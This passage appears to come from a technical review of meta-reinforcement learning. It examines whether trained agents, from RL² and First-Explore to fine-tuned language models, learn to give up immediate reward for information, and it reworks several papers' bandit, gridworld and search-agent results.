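Zintgraf and colleagues also tested a detour with a cumulative-reward objective, using the HyperX method from the previous section. Their agent looks for a treasure hidden on a circle around a mountain. It can search along the circle, or climb the mountain, see the treasure from the top and walk straight to it. It has 100 steps and gets a reward of 10 for each one it spends at the treasure. Steps elsewhere on or inside the circle give −5, and steps on the mountain give as low as −5.5.

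Climbing the mountain gives up immediate reward, and this loss counts in the agent's training. A step along the circle has roughly one chance in 60 of reaching the treasure, which makes it worth about 0.25 more than a step towards the mountain. Steps on the mountain lose up to another 0.5.

VariBAD and RL² learned only to search along the circle in all ten training runs, while HyperX learned to climb in all ten. Early in training, HyperX's bonuses for novelty and prediction errors led it to the top, where it stayed at first. Because those bonuses shrink, the climb eventually had to be worthwhile in task reward alone.

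This is better evidence than DREAM's map that a trained agent will give up reward for information. But as in the eleven-armed bandit, the agent gains far more than it gives up. By a rough calculation, an agent that climbs first reaches the treasure about ten steps sooner on average and earns 15 more on each of those steps, for a gain of about 150. The extra penalties on the mountain add up to about 2. As in that bandit, a fixed habit would do just as well, because the mountain and the number of steps were the same every time.

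### Ignoring the rewards of exploration episodes

E-RL², one of the methods that failed to learn DREAM's detours, comes from Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. It changes RL² in only one way. The researchers designate some of the episodes in each lifetime for exploration. The network still receives the rewards from these episodes as input and can learn from them what the task is like. But when training calculates how good each action was, it replaces those rewards with zero:

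Rᵢ = Σⱼ≥ᵢ γʲ rⱼ χⱼ

Here γ discounts later rewards, and χⱼ is 0 for steps in exploration episodes and 1 for the rest. An exploratory action therefore gets credit only for reward from later episodes. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that this can help when frequent small rewards would otherwise keep the agent from exploring, but that it leaves fewer rewards to learn from.

Stadie and colleagues tested E-RL² in Krazy World, a grid with eight kinds of squares. Some squares give a reward of 1, some end the episode, and others block the way or make the agent slide. The colours that identify the squares change from task to task, and the effects of the agent's actions can change too. A good agent might step once on a square that ends the episode, learn its colour and avoid that colour from then on. With a cumulative objective, the agent then loses any reward it could still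 have earned in the episode, whereas with E-RL² it loses only the rest of its time to explore.

RL² usually found one rewarding square and stopped exploring, while E-RL² had the best final score of the four methods tested. E-RL² solved many of the mazes of 20 by 20 squares, which RL² solved only occasionally. However, the researchers scored both methods only on the episodes after three exploratory ones. They had trained E-RL² to earn reward in those later episodes, but had trained RL² to earn reward in the exploratory episodes too, so RL²'s limited exploration may have partly suited its objective.

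Stadie and colleagues hope that future agents will "truly *want* to explore rather than being forced to explore by mathematical trickery". Ignoring rewards removes a reason not to explore, but it doesn't force an agent to explore, as E-RL²'s results in the bus grid show. The agent still has to discover that exploring helps. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) adds that E-RL² has to identify which exploration episodes made a later success possible. According to the same paper, DREAM avoids the chicken-and-egg problem of learning to explore and exploit at the same time, but it needs task labels and four complex, hand-designed parts.

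### Language models that search for answers

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to training language models to answer questions with a search engine. Its method, MR-Search, has the model answer a question, reflect on its answer, and then search and answer again. Each attempt is an episode, and the model can see its earlier attempts. By default, a correct answer earns reward in every episode.

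One variant ignored the rewards of the first two episodes, as in E-RL², and counted only those of the last two. This lowered accuracy on seven of eight sets of questions, by 0.3 to 4.2 percentage points. It raised accuracy only on ASearcher, a set that requires longer searches, from 41.3% to 43.2%. ASearcher's test set has about 1,400 questions, so a difference this size could be due to chance.

One possible reason for the small benefit is that the model gave up little reward by exploring. Searches carry no penalty, though the model can make only three per episode, or five on ASearcher. A thorough search early on should usually help the first answer as well as later ones. The model also isn't told during testing whether an answer was right, so it learns nothing by risking a wrong one. If so, ignoring early rewards removes a useful training signal without removing much of a deterrent to exploring.

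When Xiao and colleagues ignored later rewards in training and gave each attempt credit only for its own answer, average accuracy on the other seven sets fell from 46.0% to 43.8%. This suggests that the model had learned from later rewards to make early attempts more useful for later ones, but accuracy alone can't show whether it gave up anything to do so.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the early rewards and discounts the later ones. Its agent has up to three attempts at a task, such as a game of Minesweeper, and stops when it succeeds. With the usual discount of 0.6, a success on the second attempt counts 0.6 times as much as a success on the first, and a success on the third counts 0.36 times as much. An agent that could have succeeded on its first attempt therefore gives up some discounted reward if it uses that attempt to gather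 information instead.

Researchers can also vary the value of information by changing the discount. If an agent uses its first attempt to learn about the task, it should give up more of its chance of immediate success when later successes count for more. Jiang and colleagues report that their agents made more varied moves than agents trained on single attempts and succeeded more often, by 14 percentage points in Minesweeper. To find out what the agents gave up, researchers would also need to compare each first attempt with the one most likely to succeed immediately.

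Other researchers reward the search itself, as DREAM does. *IG-Search* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for each search according to how much the retrieved documents, compared with random ones, raise its probability of giving the correct answer. The model may search even when it would have answered correctly without searching, because training rewarded the information directly.

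## Tasks in which exploring loses reward at first

An agent searching a dark room gives up no expected reward, and DREAM's agent explored in an episode whose rewards did not count. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Ben Norman and Jeff Clune built three tasks in which exploring lowers the agent's reward from the first step. For two of them, they also built a version in which the first step loses no reward. Agents trained to maximize cumulative reward did reasonably well in the versions without the early loss but badly in those with it.

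### How training can remove exploration

Norman and Clune attribute the failure to two properties of a task. To earn the most total reward, the agent must first take actions that lower its immediate reward. Those actions are worthwhile only if the agent then uses what it learned reliably enough.

An untrained network can't yet use the information it finds by exploring, so it faces the chicken-and-egg problem that Liu and colleagues described. In their eight-action example, the agent lost nothing by exploring, but in Norman and Clune's tasks, an untrained agent loses reward on average when it explores, so training makes it explore less. Eventually it stops exploring, and more training doesn't help because it no longer gets the experiences it would need to learn from.

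### A bandit with a guaranteed reward

The simplest of the three tasks is a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. Arm 1 always gives 0.5. For each new bandit, the researchers draw the average rewards of the other nine arms from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and they add noise to the reward from every pull of those arms.

Arm 1 always gives 0.5, while an untried arm gives 0 on average, so the first try loses 0.5 on average. But the best of the other nine arms averages about 1.49, nearly three times the guaranteed reward. In the version without the early loss, arm 1 always gives 0, so the first try loses nothing on average.

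| Method | Total reward when arm 1 gives 0.5 | Total reward when arm 1 gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 128.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | 122.7 |
| UCB | 116.8 | 116.1 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 117.9 |

When arm 1 paid a guaranteed 0.5, four of the five RL² training runs produced an agent that pulled only arm 1 and earned exactly 50. Since the five runs averaged 56.1, the fifth must have earned about 80. The four agents took the greedy action on every pull, so they never gave up expected reward for information.

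In the version where arm 1 gives 0, exploring still loses reward later on. Once an agent has found an arm that seems to average 1, it gives up about 1 in expected reward each time it tries an unfamiliar arm. A greedy agent would settle on the first arm that kept looking better than 0 and, by a rough calculation, would earn less than 100. RL² earned 117.9, so it must sometimes have tried other arms when it already had a good one. It is unclear from the score whether it did so for the information or through noise. But training on cumulative reward can evidently produce an agent that gives up expected reward while exploring, at least when the first tries lose no reward.

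### Treasures and traps in the dark

In Dark Treasure Rooms, the agent starts in the middle of a 9 by 9 grid and sees only its own coordinates. Eight objects lie at random positions, each with a value drawn uniformly between ρ and 2. The agent receives an object's value by stepping onto the object, at most once per episode, and the object reappears in the same place in the next episode. An episode lasts nine steps, and an agent that stands still earns 0.

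In the main version, ρ is −4 and a lifetime has ten episodes. One object in three is a treasure, worth 1 on average, and the rest are traps, worth −2 on average. The first visit to an unknown object therefore loses 1 on average. If the object turns out to be a treasure, the agent can return to it in each of the n later episodes, so the expected total is

−1 + n × 1/3 × 1

This is positive only when n is more than 3. Since 8 objects lie on 81 squares, stepping onto an unexplored square loses about 0.1 reward on average.

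Norman and Clune also trained agents with two higher values of ρ. They chose one so that a first visit yields a net gain in reward after more than two revisits, and the other so that it does so after more than one. When ρ is 0, every object is a treasure, so exploring raises the agent's reward immediately. That version had only six episodes.

| ρ | Average reward of a first visit | Revisits needed | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
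|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −1 | more than 3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| −3.46 | −0.73 | more than 2 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| −2.83 | −0.41 | more than 1 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0 (six episodes) | 1 | none | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |

With ρ at −4, RL² and VariBAD rarely moved. HyperX moved much more, but mostly over squares it had already visited. It had learned from its bonuses to climb the mountain in Zintgraf and colleagues' treasure task, but here the bonuses only delayed the failure. As they shrank, HyperX also learned to stay still, and the result was the same when the researchers trained it for ten times as long or a tenth as long.

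The table comes close to a test of varying how much immediate reward exploring loses, but each row required separately trained agents. Raising ρ also makes treasures more common, so the immediate loss and the value of the information changed together.

### A maze with hidden penalties

Ray Maze poses the same problem in a more complex setting, a randomly generated maze. The agent receives 15 distance measurements, which also show where the goals are. Each of the three goals has a 30% chance of giving +1 and otherwise gives −1, and the agent can't tell which by looking. Only the first goal it reaches in an episode counts. A lifetime has four episodes.

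A first visit to a goal loses 0.4 on average, and each later episode adds 0.3 because the agent can return to a good goal. Visiting an unknown goal is therefore worth 0.5 with three episodes left after the visit, 0.2 with two left and −0.1 with one left. The best policy visits a goal in the first episode and tries another in the second only if the first gave −1. If neither was good, it avoids the remaining goal. This policy earns 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.64 on average, which is an upper bound because the agent may not reach a goal in time.

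First-Explore earned a reward of 0.47. RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot and earned 0 in every run. HyperX averaged 0.07, and its agents barely moved in four of the five runs.

This maze could also show whether an agent takes the remaining time into account. An agent that has found no good goal gives up 0.4 reward by trying an unknown one, whichever episode it is in, but the best policy tries one in the second episode and not in the third. Norman and Clune report only the running total of reward, not how often agents tried new goals in each episode. They also did not test a version of the maze without the early loss, so the other methods may have failed partly because the maze was hard to learn.

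### Why a network could learn to use the informative arm

In Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit, the informative arm also gives less immediate reward than the others, but a network trained on cumulative reward learned to pull it. One reason is that pulling this arm became worthwhile even before the network could use its clue very reliably.

Suppose an agent pulls the informative arm first, then follows the clue with probability q and otherwise pulls ordinary arms at random. It earns 0.55 on the first pull. On each of the four later pulls, it earns 5 if it follows the clue and 1.4 on average if it doesn't, for a total of 6.15 + 14.4q. Five random pulls of ordinary arms earn 7, so starting with the informative arm is better when q is above about 6%. The threshold is about 10% with the discount Wang and colleagues used in training, and about 20% for an agent that has already learned to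 search the ordinary arms one by one.

Norman and Clune make a similar calculation for the ten-episode treasure room. An agent that finds a treasure in the first episode has nine chances to return to it and must take more than three of them, so its threshold is one third. This assumes that the agent stands still when it fails to use the information. If it instead returns to the object whether it was a treasure or a trap, each mistake loses 1 on average, and the threshold rises to 83%.

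The agent's mistakes matter in the same way in the guaranteed-arm bandit. Suppose the agent has found the best arm but chooses it only with probability q, and otherwise pulls one of the nine uncertain arms at random. It earns about 1.49q per pull, so it beats the guaranteed 0.5 only when q is above about 34%. If all its mistakes were pulls of arm 1, they would lose no reward compared with staying there, and the threshold would be only a few per cent.

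| Task | What the agent does when it fails to use the information | How often it must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven-armed bandit | pulls an ordinary arm at random | more than 6% |
| Guaranteed-arm bandit | pulls an uncertain arm at random | more than 34% |
| Treasure room, ρ = −4 | stands still | more than 33% |
| Treasure room, ρ = −4 | returns to treasures and traps alike | more than 83% |
| Ray Maze | avoids all goals | more than 44% |

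Apart from the one-third figure, these are rough calculations that leave out much of what happens in training, but they show why mistakes early in training matter. An agent that ignores the clue in the eleven-armed bandit still earns the 1.4 per pull it would have earned anyway, whereas one that keeps trying arms at random in the guaranteed-arm bandit falls 0.5 further behind with every pull. Always pulling arm 1 is also easy to learn because it needs no memory, so a network can settle on it before learning anything about how to use results.

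But a low threshold isn't enough by itself. With ρ at −2.83, an agent that otherwise stands still needs to return to a treasure on only 11% of its nine chances for exploring to be worthwhile, yet all three cumulative-reward methods scored below 1. An agent in the treasure room has to remember a place and walk back to it in a later episode, whereas an agent in the eleven-armed bandit only has to choose the right arm on the next pull. The entropy bonus also kept Wang and colleagues' network trying the informative arm while it learned to make that choice.

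### Two policies and a search

First-Explore avoids the problem by training one policy to explore and another to exploit. In each training task, the explore policy plays an episode, which goes into memory. The exploit policy then uses that memory to play one episode for reward, but only the explore policy's episodes accumulate in memory. The two policies share a transformer and differ only in its last layer.

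Both policies learn by imitating their own earlier actions. If an exploit episode earns at least as much as the best earlier one on the same task, training makes the exploit policy more likely to repeat the actions in that episode. If it earns strictly more, training also makes the explore policy more likely to repeat the actions it took just before that episode. The explore policy is thus rewarded for helping the exploit policy improve, regardless of the reward it loses itself, so it can learn to step on traps long before doing so could increase total reward.

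The explore policy therefore has a free-exploration objective, as DREAM's did, but it is trained on later task reward instead of on identifying the task, so it isn't rewarded for collecting facts that never help. However, the training signal records only whether the exploit policy improved. An exploring episode that raises the best return by 0.1 counts as much as one that raises it by 1, so the explore policy may favour frequent small improvements over rare large ones.

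Norman and Clune use a search after training to set how much reward the agent gives up, since neither policy controls this amount. On new tasks, they try different values of k, the number of episodes the agent explores before exploiting for the rest. They keep the k with the highest total reward, counting any reward lost while exploring, and the agent uses it on every task.

The treasure room shows what the search has to balance. Suppose an ideal agent visits nine new squares in each exploring episode. It finds 8/9 of an object per episode on average, and suppose it can later collect every treasure it has found. Over ten episodes, its expected total is

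8/9 × k × (−1 + (10 − k)/3)

| Exploring episodes (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 0 | 1.78 | 2.96 | 3.56 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 1.78 | 0 |

More exploring finds more treasures but leaves fewer episodes in which to collect them. Nine steps are too few to reach many scattered treasures, so the best number of exploring episodes, k, should be lower than this trade-off alone suggests. The trained agent explored for two episodes and earned 2.0. Norman and Clune calculate that an agent with one perfect exploring episode could earn at most 1.78.

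Under the same formula, exploring has no advantage in a lifetime of four episodes. Researchers could repeat the search for a shorter or longer lifetime without retraining the networks, and the agent would give up less or more reward. This change would come from the search, because the explore policy itself would take the same losses with one episode left as with nine.

In the bandit with the guaranteed arm, First-Explore's reward per pull rose sharply from near 0 to near the maximum at about the tenth pull, roughly the time it takes to try the nine uncertain arms once. Because k is fixed, an agent that finds an excellent arm on its second pull keeps exploring, even though each exploratory pull then gives up much more than 0.5 in reward. First-Explore still beat Thompson sampling and UCB, which do respond to each result.

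In Ray Maze, the fixed switch accounts for most of First-Explore's shortfall. The best policy explores in the second episode only if the first goal was bad. An agent that visits a new goal in every exploring episode must decide in advance how many times to explore. It does best by exploring once, which earns an average of 0.5, close to First-Explore's 0.47.

### How strong the comparison is

Norman and Clune tuned RL² separately for each version of the bandit, an advantage they did not give First-Explore. They left VariBAD and HyperX out of the bandit comparison because neither did well even without the guaranteed reward. In the treasure rooms, the other methods used the default settings of their published code for grid tasks, and the variations the researchers tried were no better. First-Explore trained there for 50 hours and the other methods for 10, by which time their scores had stopped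 improving.

First-Explore also differs from the other methods in ways unrelated to its two policies. It uses a transformer and its own training procedure, and it had the highest score even where exploring did not lose reward at first. The researchers did not report results for the same transformer trained with one policy on cumulative reward, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from separating exploration from exploitation. The paired versions of each task are stronger evidence because they compare each method with itself. RL² earned 92% as much as First-Explore in the bandit without a guaranteed reward and 44% as much in the bandit with one. In the treasure rooms, VariBAD earned 86% as much as First-Explore when exploring did not lose reward at first and 10% as much when it did.

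The reported significance tests are little help in judging how much results vary between training runs. The paper gives p-values below 0.00001 from a rank test, but with five runs per method the smallest possible value is about 0.008, so the tests must have treated individual test tasks as separate observations. This hardly matters in the treasure rooms, where the gap between methods is several times the spread between runs. It matters more for First-Explore's lead over Thompson sampling in the bandit, where the averages differ by 4.4 and the standard deviations are 2.0 and 2.5.

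One weakness of the method that Norman and Clune describe is that the explore policy learns to help only the next exploit episode, so it doesn't plan a series of explorations. Their example is someone who has four days to explore a plain and must start from the centre each day. Walking outward in a spiral covers the most new ground on the first day, but the person must then cross old ground on the second. Exploring a different quarter each day avoids this. Norman and Clune suggest giving the explore policy credit for all later exploit episodes.

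The other safety weakness is that an explore policy that ignores the reward it loses also ignores penalties meant to prevent harm. A robot cook trained this way might try dangerous actions in a real kitchen because the results are informative. A separate safety penalty for the explore policy might prevent this, but the researchers did not test one.

### An agent that knew how many episodes it had

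Experiments with a much larger agent test more directly whether the amount of reward given up to explore changes with the horizon. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained an agent called AdA in simulated three-dimensional worlds with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Many tasks have hidden rules, such as which two objects combine to make a third, and the agent has to discover them by experiment. AdA adapted to new tasks about as fast as trained human players.

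Across its test tasks, AdA scored almost the same in the first of eight episodes as it did when it had only one episode. It received the number of episodes as an input, so if it gave up reward to learn things for later, it should have earned less in the first of eight.

Norman and Clune take this to mean that AdA always maximized the reward of the current episode. AdA's own team suggests, more cautiously, that this behaviour may have been the best policy for those tasks or may reveal a limitation of the training. Training counted the rewards of every episode but discounted later rewards, which may have discouraged AdA from giving up reward early.

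There are two other reasons to interpret the result cautiously. AdA had trained with one to six episodes per task, so it had never trained with eight. And if experimenting was also the fastest way to earn reward in the first episode, an agent that valued information would not have had to give up any reward to get it. AdA clearly did experiment and use what it learned, but the team found no sign that it accepted a lower reward early on when it had more episodes ahead.

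### Later results and possible fixes

One way to break the cycle is to train the agent on data that always include exploration. Rentschler and Roberts did this in the experiments where exploration emerged without a bonus. They trained their network on records of randomly chosen actions instead of its own choices, so it kept learning from examples of every arm however greedy it became.

This helps to reconcile their result with Norman and Clune's. Rentschler and Roberts argue that exploration can emerge from reward alone if the environment stays the same for long enough, the agent has memory, and training connects early actions to later rewards. RL² on the guaranteed-arm bandit seems to meet all three conditions, yet it stopped exploring in four of five runs, so how the agent gets its training data may matter too. Training Rentschler and Roberts's network on the guaranteed-arm bandit would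 be a good test, since their own bandit had no arm with a known reward.

Language models trained on their own choices also become greedier. In *When Greedy Wins*, a model chose the arm with the best record on 49% of the first 50 pulls before training and on 78% after training on ordinary bandit rewards. Its average reward over those pulls rose from 0.55 to 0.81, so most of this change was an improvement. But in 3 of 64 test episodes, the trained model stopped pulling the best arm entirely after pull 150, which did not happen with the untrained model. This failure is much milder than RL²'s, and these bandits had no guaranteed reward to draw the model away from exploring.

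*In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) removes the conflict between exploration and reward by leaving out task reward. Its agent collects data to find out which of several hypotheses is true, and its reward is the probability it can assign to the most likely one at the end. In another version, the agent decides when to stop and loses a little reward for each extra step. Because the agent earns no task reward while exploring, this setup can't show how much task reward it would give up to gather information. First-Explore has no stopping rule, and Norman and Clune suggest learning one.

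The first-attempt scores of Jiang and colleagues' agents are evidence that a language model can learn to give up immediate reward for information. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by these agents and by the strongest single-attempt method.

| Task | Training | Solved on first attempt | Solved within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | three attempts | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Minesweeper | single attempts | 52.0 | 55.1 |
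| Webshop | three attempts | 67.8 | 89.1 |
| Webshop | single attempts | 73.4 | 75.2 |
| Sokoban | three attempts | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Sokoban | single attempts | 41.6 | 44.1 |

In Minesweeper and in Webshop, a simulated online shop, agents trained on three attempts did worse on the first attempt than agents trained on single attempts, but much better by the third. The early loss was worthwhile under their training objective, which discounts later successes by a factor of 0.6 per attempt. The Minesweeper agent scored 60.4 on this measure, compared with 53.8 for the single-attempt agent.

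The lower first score might come from gathering information, but the single-attempt agents had also practised first attempts more. To equalize the amount of training data, Jiang and colleagues gave them 24 separate attempts at each task per update, while the other agents had 8 series of up to three. Results from Sokoban, where the whole puzzle is visible from the start, count somewhat against the difference in practice as the explanation. The agents there differed in practice by the same amount, yet the one trained on three attempts did no worse on its first. A more direct test would train one agent on both kinds of task and tell it before each first attempt whether any more would follow.

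## Changing how long information stays useful

An agent that explores in order to use what it learns should be willing to give up more immediate reward when more choices remain and when the information would improve each of those choices more. On its last choice, it should give up none, though it may still try something new if it loses nothing by doing so. People come close to this pattern. *Random Exploration is Random* reports that they favour the more informative option more strongly with six free choices ahead than with one.

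Designers can make an agent's choice to gather information depend on how long that information will stay useful. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) describes a web agent that can take a one-time penalty to ask about a user's preference and then use the answer in later tasks. The agent uses a formula that bases an answer's value on the remaining tasks. Compared with a method that values answers only for the current task, the agent scored 0.011 lower when there was one task and 0.175 higher when there were twenty. A meta-RL agent has no such formula, so it has to learn any sensitivity to the horizon during training.

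Researchers have mostly tested whether the horizon affects how much reward an agent gives up for information by training a separate agent for each horizon. If those agents give up different amounts, training has fitted the amount to the horizon, but each agent may still be following a fixed habit. To show that a trained agent can adjust the amount, researchers would have to vary the horizon for that same agent.

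### When the best policy is not to explore

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, used a two-armed bandit in which one arm always gives 0 and the other has an average reward, μ, that differs from task to task. They drew μ from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σp, and added noise with standard deviation σl to each pull of the uncertain arm. The expected reward from the first pull of that arm is therefore exactly 1 lower than from the arm that gives 0, whatever the other settings.

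The information is more valuable when σp is larger, because the uncertain arm is then better than the safe one more often and by a wider margin. The following figures are for the noiseless case, in which one pull reveals μ.

| σp | Chance that the uncertain arm is better | Information value per later pull | Shortest lifetime in which trying it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | 237 pulls |
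| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 14 pulls |
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 4 pulls |
| 4 | 40% | 1.145 | 2 pulls |

Noise makes each pull less informative. To find the best number of exploratory pulls, n, in a lifetime of T pulls, Lange and Sprekeler maximize

−n + (T − n) × E[μ × P(μ̂ > 0)]

The first term is the reward the agent loses while exploring. The second is the reward it gets afterwards, when it keeps pulling the uncertain arm only if its estimate, μ̂, is above 0. With σp and σl both at 1, the shortest lifetime in which exploring is worthwhile rises from 14 pulls to 41.

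The formula sharply divides the settings into those where the agent should explore and then choose and those where it should never try the uncertain arm. Not exploring can be right even when the better arm would give a large reward, because the agent may be unable to identify it in time to benefit. As the lifetime grows, exploring becomes worthwhile in more settings.

Lange and Sprekeler call this solution Bayes-optimal, but the formula fixes n in advance. A truly Bayes-optimal agent could stop exploring after a few bad results, or return to the safe arm later if results got worse. With noisy rewards, exploring would therefore be worthwhile for it in somewhat shorter lifetimes than the formula gives.

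The researchers then trained recurrent networks to maximize cumulative reward, using a grid of values for σp and σl and separate networks for each lifetime. At every step, a network received its last action, the resulting reward and the time. They measured exploration by counting how often the networks pulled the uncertain arm in test bandits where μ was always −1.

This count is unusually close to a measure of how much expected reward the agent gives up to explore. The results average −1, which is what a well-trained agent expects before it starts, so its estimate tends to stay near −1 as the evidence comes in. The agent therefore gives up roughly 1 in expected reward with each exploratory pull, or somewhat less if it continues mainly after lucky results.

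The trained networks fell into the same two regions. Some explored and then settled on an arm, while others always chose the safe arm, even in tasks where the uncertain one was better. The boundary moved with the lifetime as the formula predicts. Lange and Sprekeler show the agreement with side-by-side maps of the predicted and observed pulls, but they give no numerical measure of fit.

Near the boundary, chance had a large influence on how much a network explored. The researchers trained 1,000 networks with different starting weights on a setting where exploring was slightly better. Some never pulled the uncertain arm, while the others explored by widely varying amounts. An average over several networks can therefore mislead, because it may show a moderate amount of exploration that none of them had learned. Farther from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted a similar strategy.

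These networks did better than the RL² agents in Norman and Clune's bandit with a guaranteed reward. Most of those agents stopped exploring, although they could have more than doubled their reward. Lange and Sprekeler's networks split between exploring and not exploring only where the two earned nearly the same. One possible reason for the difference is that their networks had a single uncertain arm to learn about instead of nine. Lange and Sprekeler also started with a large entropy bonus and lowered it gradually, which they found important for training.

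A second experiment used a 6-by-6 grid with three hidden goals. The smallest reward was always in the same place, the medium one could be in any of five places, and the largest could be in any of eleven places farther away. Reaching a goal sent the agent back to the start, so it could collect the same reward repeatedly. Searching for a larger reward therefore meant giving up trips to the small one, and that loss counted in training.

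Agents trained on short lifetimes repeatedly walked to the small reward. Those trained on longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those trained on the longest searched for the largest. Late in a lifetime, agents that had found a distant goal switched to the small one when too few steps remained to reach it. They were evidently keeping track of time, but an agent with a complete map would have switched too, so the switch isn't evidence of how they valued information.

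Both experiments confirm the prediction for training, but they don't show that any single network would change how much reward it gives up for information. When Lange and Sprekeler tested the grid agents on lifetimes other than the one they had trained on, the agents earned less per step, and the loss grew with the mismatch. This is hardly a fair test of the agents' judgement, since an agent trained only on 20-step lifetimes has had no chance to learn how to act in a 100-step one. But it does mean that what the agents had learned about exploring was partly specific to the lifetime they trained on.

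### Why near-optimal reward is too coarse a test

A Bayes-optimal network would, by definition, give up the right amount of immediate reward for information at each horizon. Mikulik and colleagues come closest to showing that trained networks do this. They compared ten trained networks per task with the optimal agent on four two-armed bandits and ten prediction tasks. The networks differed early in training and then converged on nearly the same behaviour as the optimal agent. However, they trained every network on lifetimes of 20 steps. They also ran trained networks for 30 steps to test generalization, but didn't measure whether exploration depended on the number of steps left.

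For the bandits, the researchers measured similarity by average reward, because several different policies can be equally good. This measure misses differences that hardly affect reward, which could include differences in what a network does on its last few pulls.

Their reference agent also has a problem at the end of a lifetime. It chose arms by the Gittins index, with each reward counting 0.95 times as much as the one before. In its standard form, the index assumes an endless series of pulls and would score the unknown arm from the earlier example at about 0.90. A player following the index would therefore choose that arm over a safe 0.5 even on the last pull, giving up 0.2 in expected reward for information it could no longer use. A network that copied this player exactly would fail the horizon test, even though it would earn only slightly less than one that turned greedy at the right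 moment.

Mikulik and colleagues also translated internal states between the networks and the optimal agent. The outputs matched almost perfectly when they translated a network's states into the optimal agent's, but were sometimes wrong when they translated in the other direction.

The researchers suspect that the networks remember more than they need. The optimal agent treats heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as the same evidence, since both contain two heads and one tail. A network may store them as two different states, and then there is no rule for choosing which one to match to the optimal agent's single state.

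So the networks appear to hold the counts from which an agent can form a belief about each arm. An agent needs these counts to weigh the value of information, but they aren't sufficient. Thompson sampling needs the same counts, and it explores as much on the last pull as on the first if its beliefs haven't changed.

### Exploring when training gives no credit for later reward

Rentschler and Roberts varied the horizon more directly. They weakened each of their three conditions for exploration in turn: a repeating environment, memory, and credit for later reward.

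The tasks came in blocks. After every episode (a single pull in the bandit), there was a 1/n chance that a new task would replace the old one, so blocks lasted n episodes on average. Unlike an agent with a fixed lifetime, an agent here always expects n − 1 more episodes after the current one, however long the block has already lasted. It should become greedier as it learns, but not because it expects fewer episodes to remain.

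The agent was Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned by training a small set of added weights. Training used deep Q-learning, which moves the agent's estimate of each action's value towards the reward that followed plus a discounted estimate of the reward it can get afterwards.

A separate discount between episodes, γ, was normally 0.9, so each later episode in a block counted 0.9 × (1 − 1/n) times as much as the one before it. The second column of the table adds up these weights to give the effective number of later episodes that training took into account. Scores run from 0 for a random agent to 1 for one that knows the task. The gridworld is a version of Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes to avoid, in which reaching the goal after t steps gives a reward of 1/t.

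| Mean block length (n) | Effective later episodes | Bandit, trained agent | Bandit, Thompson sampling | Gridworld, trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.7 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.050 |

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears when the environment stops repeating, but the bottom row can't support this for the bandit. When a new bandit arrives after every pull, the agent has no evidence about any arm. If no position is better on average, all arms look equally good, so every policy has an expected score of 0 and no choice gives up expected reward. To test whether the amount of reward the agent gives up for information falls to zero, the researchers would have needed an arm with a known reward.

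The memory results have a similar weakness. The researchers shortened the history that the model could read, which was measured in tokens, the small units that make up a language model's input.

| Tokens of history | Bandit | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 | −0.052 | not reported |

Performance collapses sooner in the gridworld because its episodes take up more tokens. But an agent that can't remember its results would score lower even if it explored as much as before, because it couldn't use them.

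For the third condition, the researchers set γ to 0, so that rewards from later episodes did not count in training. The bandit agent performed about as well as before, while the gridworld score fell from 0.670 to 0.408. The gridworld agent could still learn to search within an episode, because rewards from the current episode still counted.

### Thompson sampling by accident

Rentschler and Roberts attribute the bandit result to pseudo-Thompson sampling, in which accidental variation in the network's estimates acts like random draws from the plausible values. If they are right, exploration can raise later reward as a by-product of how the network estimates values, without training ever having credited it for doing so. An observer who saw the agent try unfamiliar arms, learn from them and earn more could easily mistake this for instrumental information-seeking. Varying the number of remaining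 pulls would distinguish the two, because an agent of this kind would give up the same immediate reward whether one pull remained or a hundred.

The evidence for the mechanism comes from running the agent many times on the same bandit, each time after a different history of random actions. Its choices differed widely between runs at first and became more alike as it gathered results. That fits Thompson sampling, but also an agent whose early choices depend on irrelevant history in some cruder way. A stronger test would compare an arm the agent has pulled three times with one it has pulled thirty times, and check whether its estimates for the first vary more between runs by the amount expected under Thompson sampling.

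Another explanation is simpler and needs no sampling. A purely greedy agent switches arms when its current arm's expected reward falls below another's. Suppose every arm's chance of a reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An arm that fails on its first pull then has an expected reward of 1/3, compared with 1/2 for an untried arm, so switching gives up no expected immediate reward. Such an agent would try several arms early and settle later, and its early choices would differ between runs depending on which pulls were rewarded.

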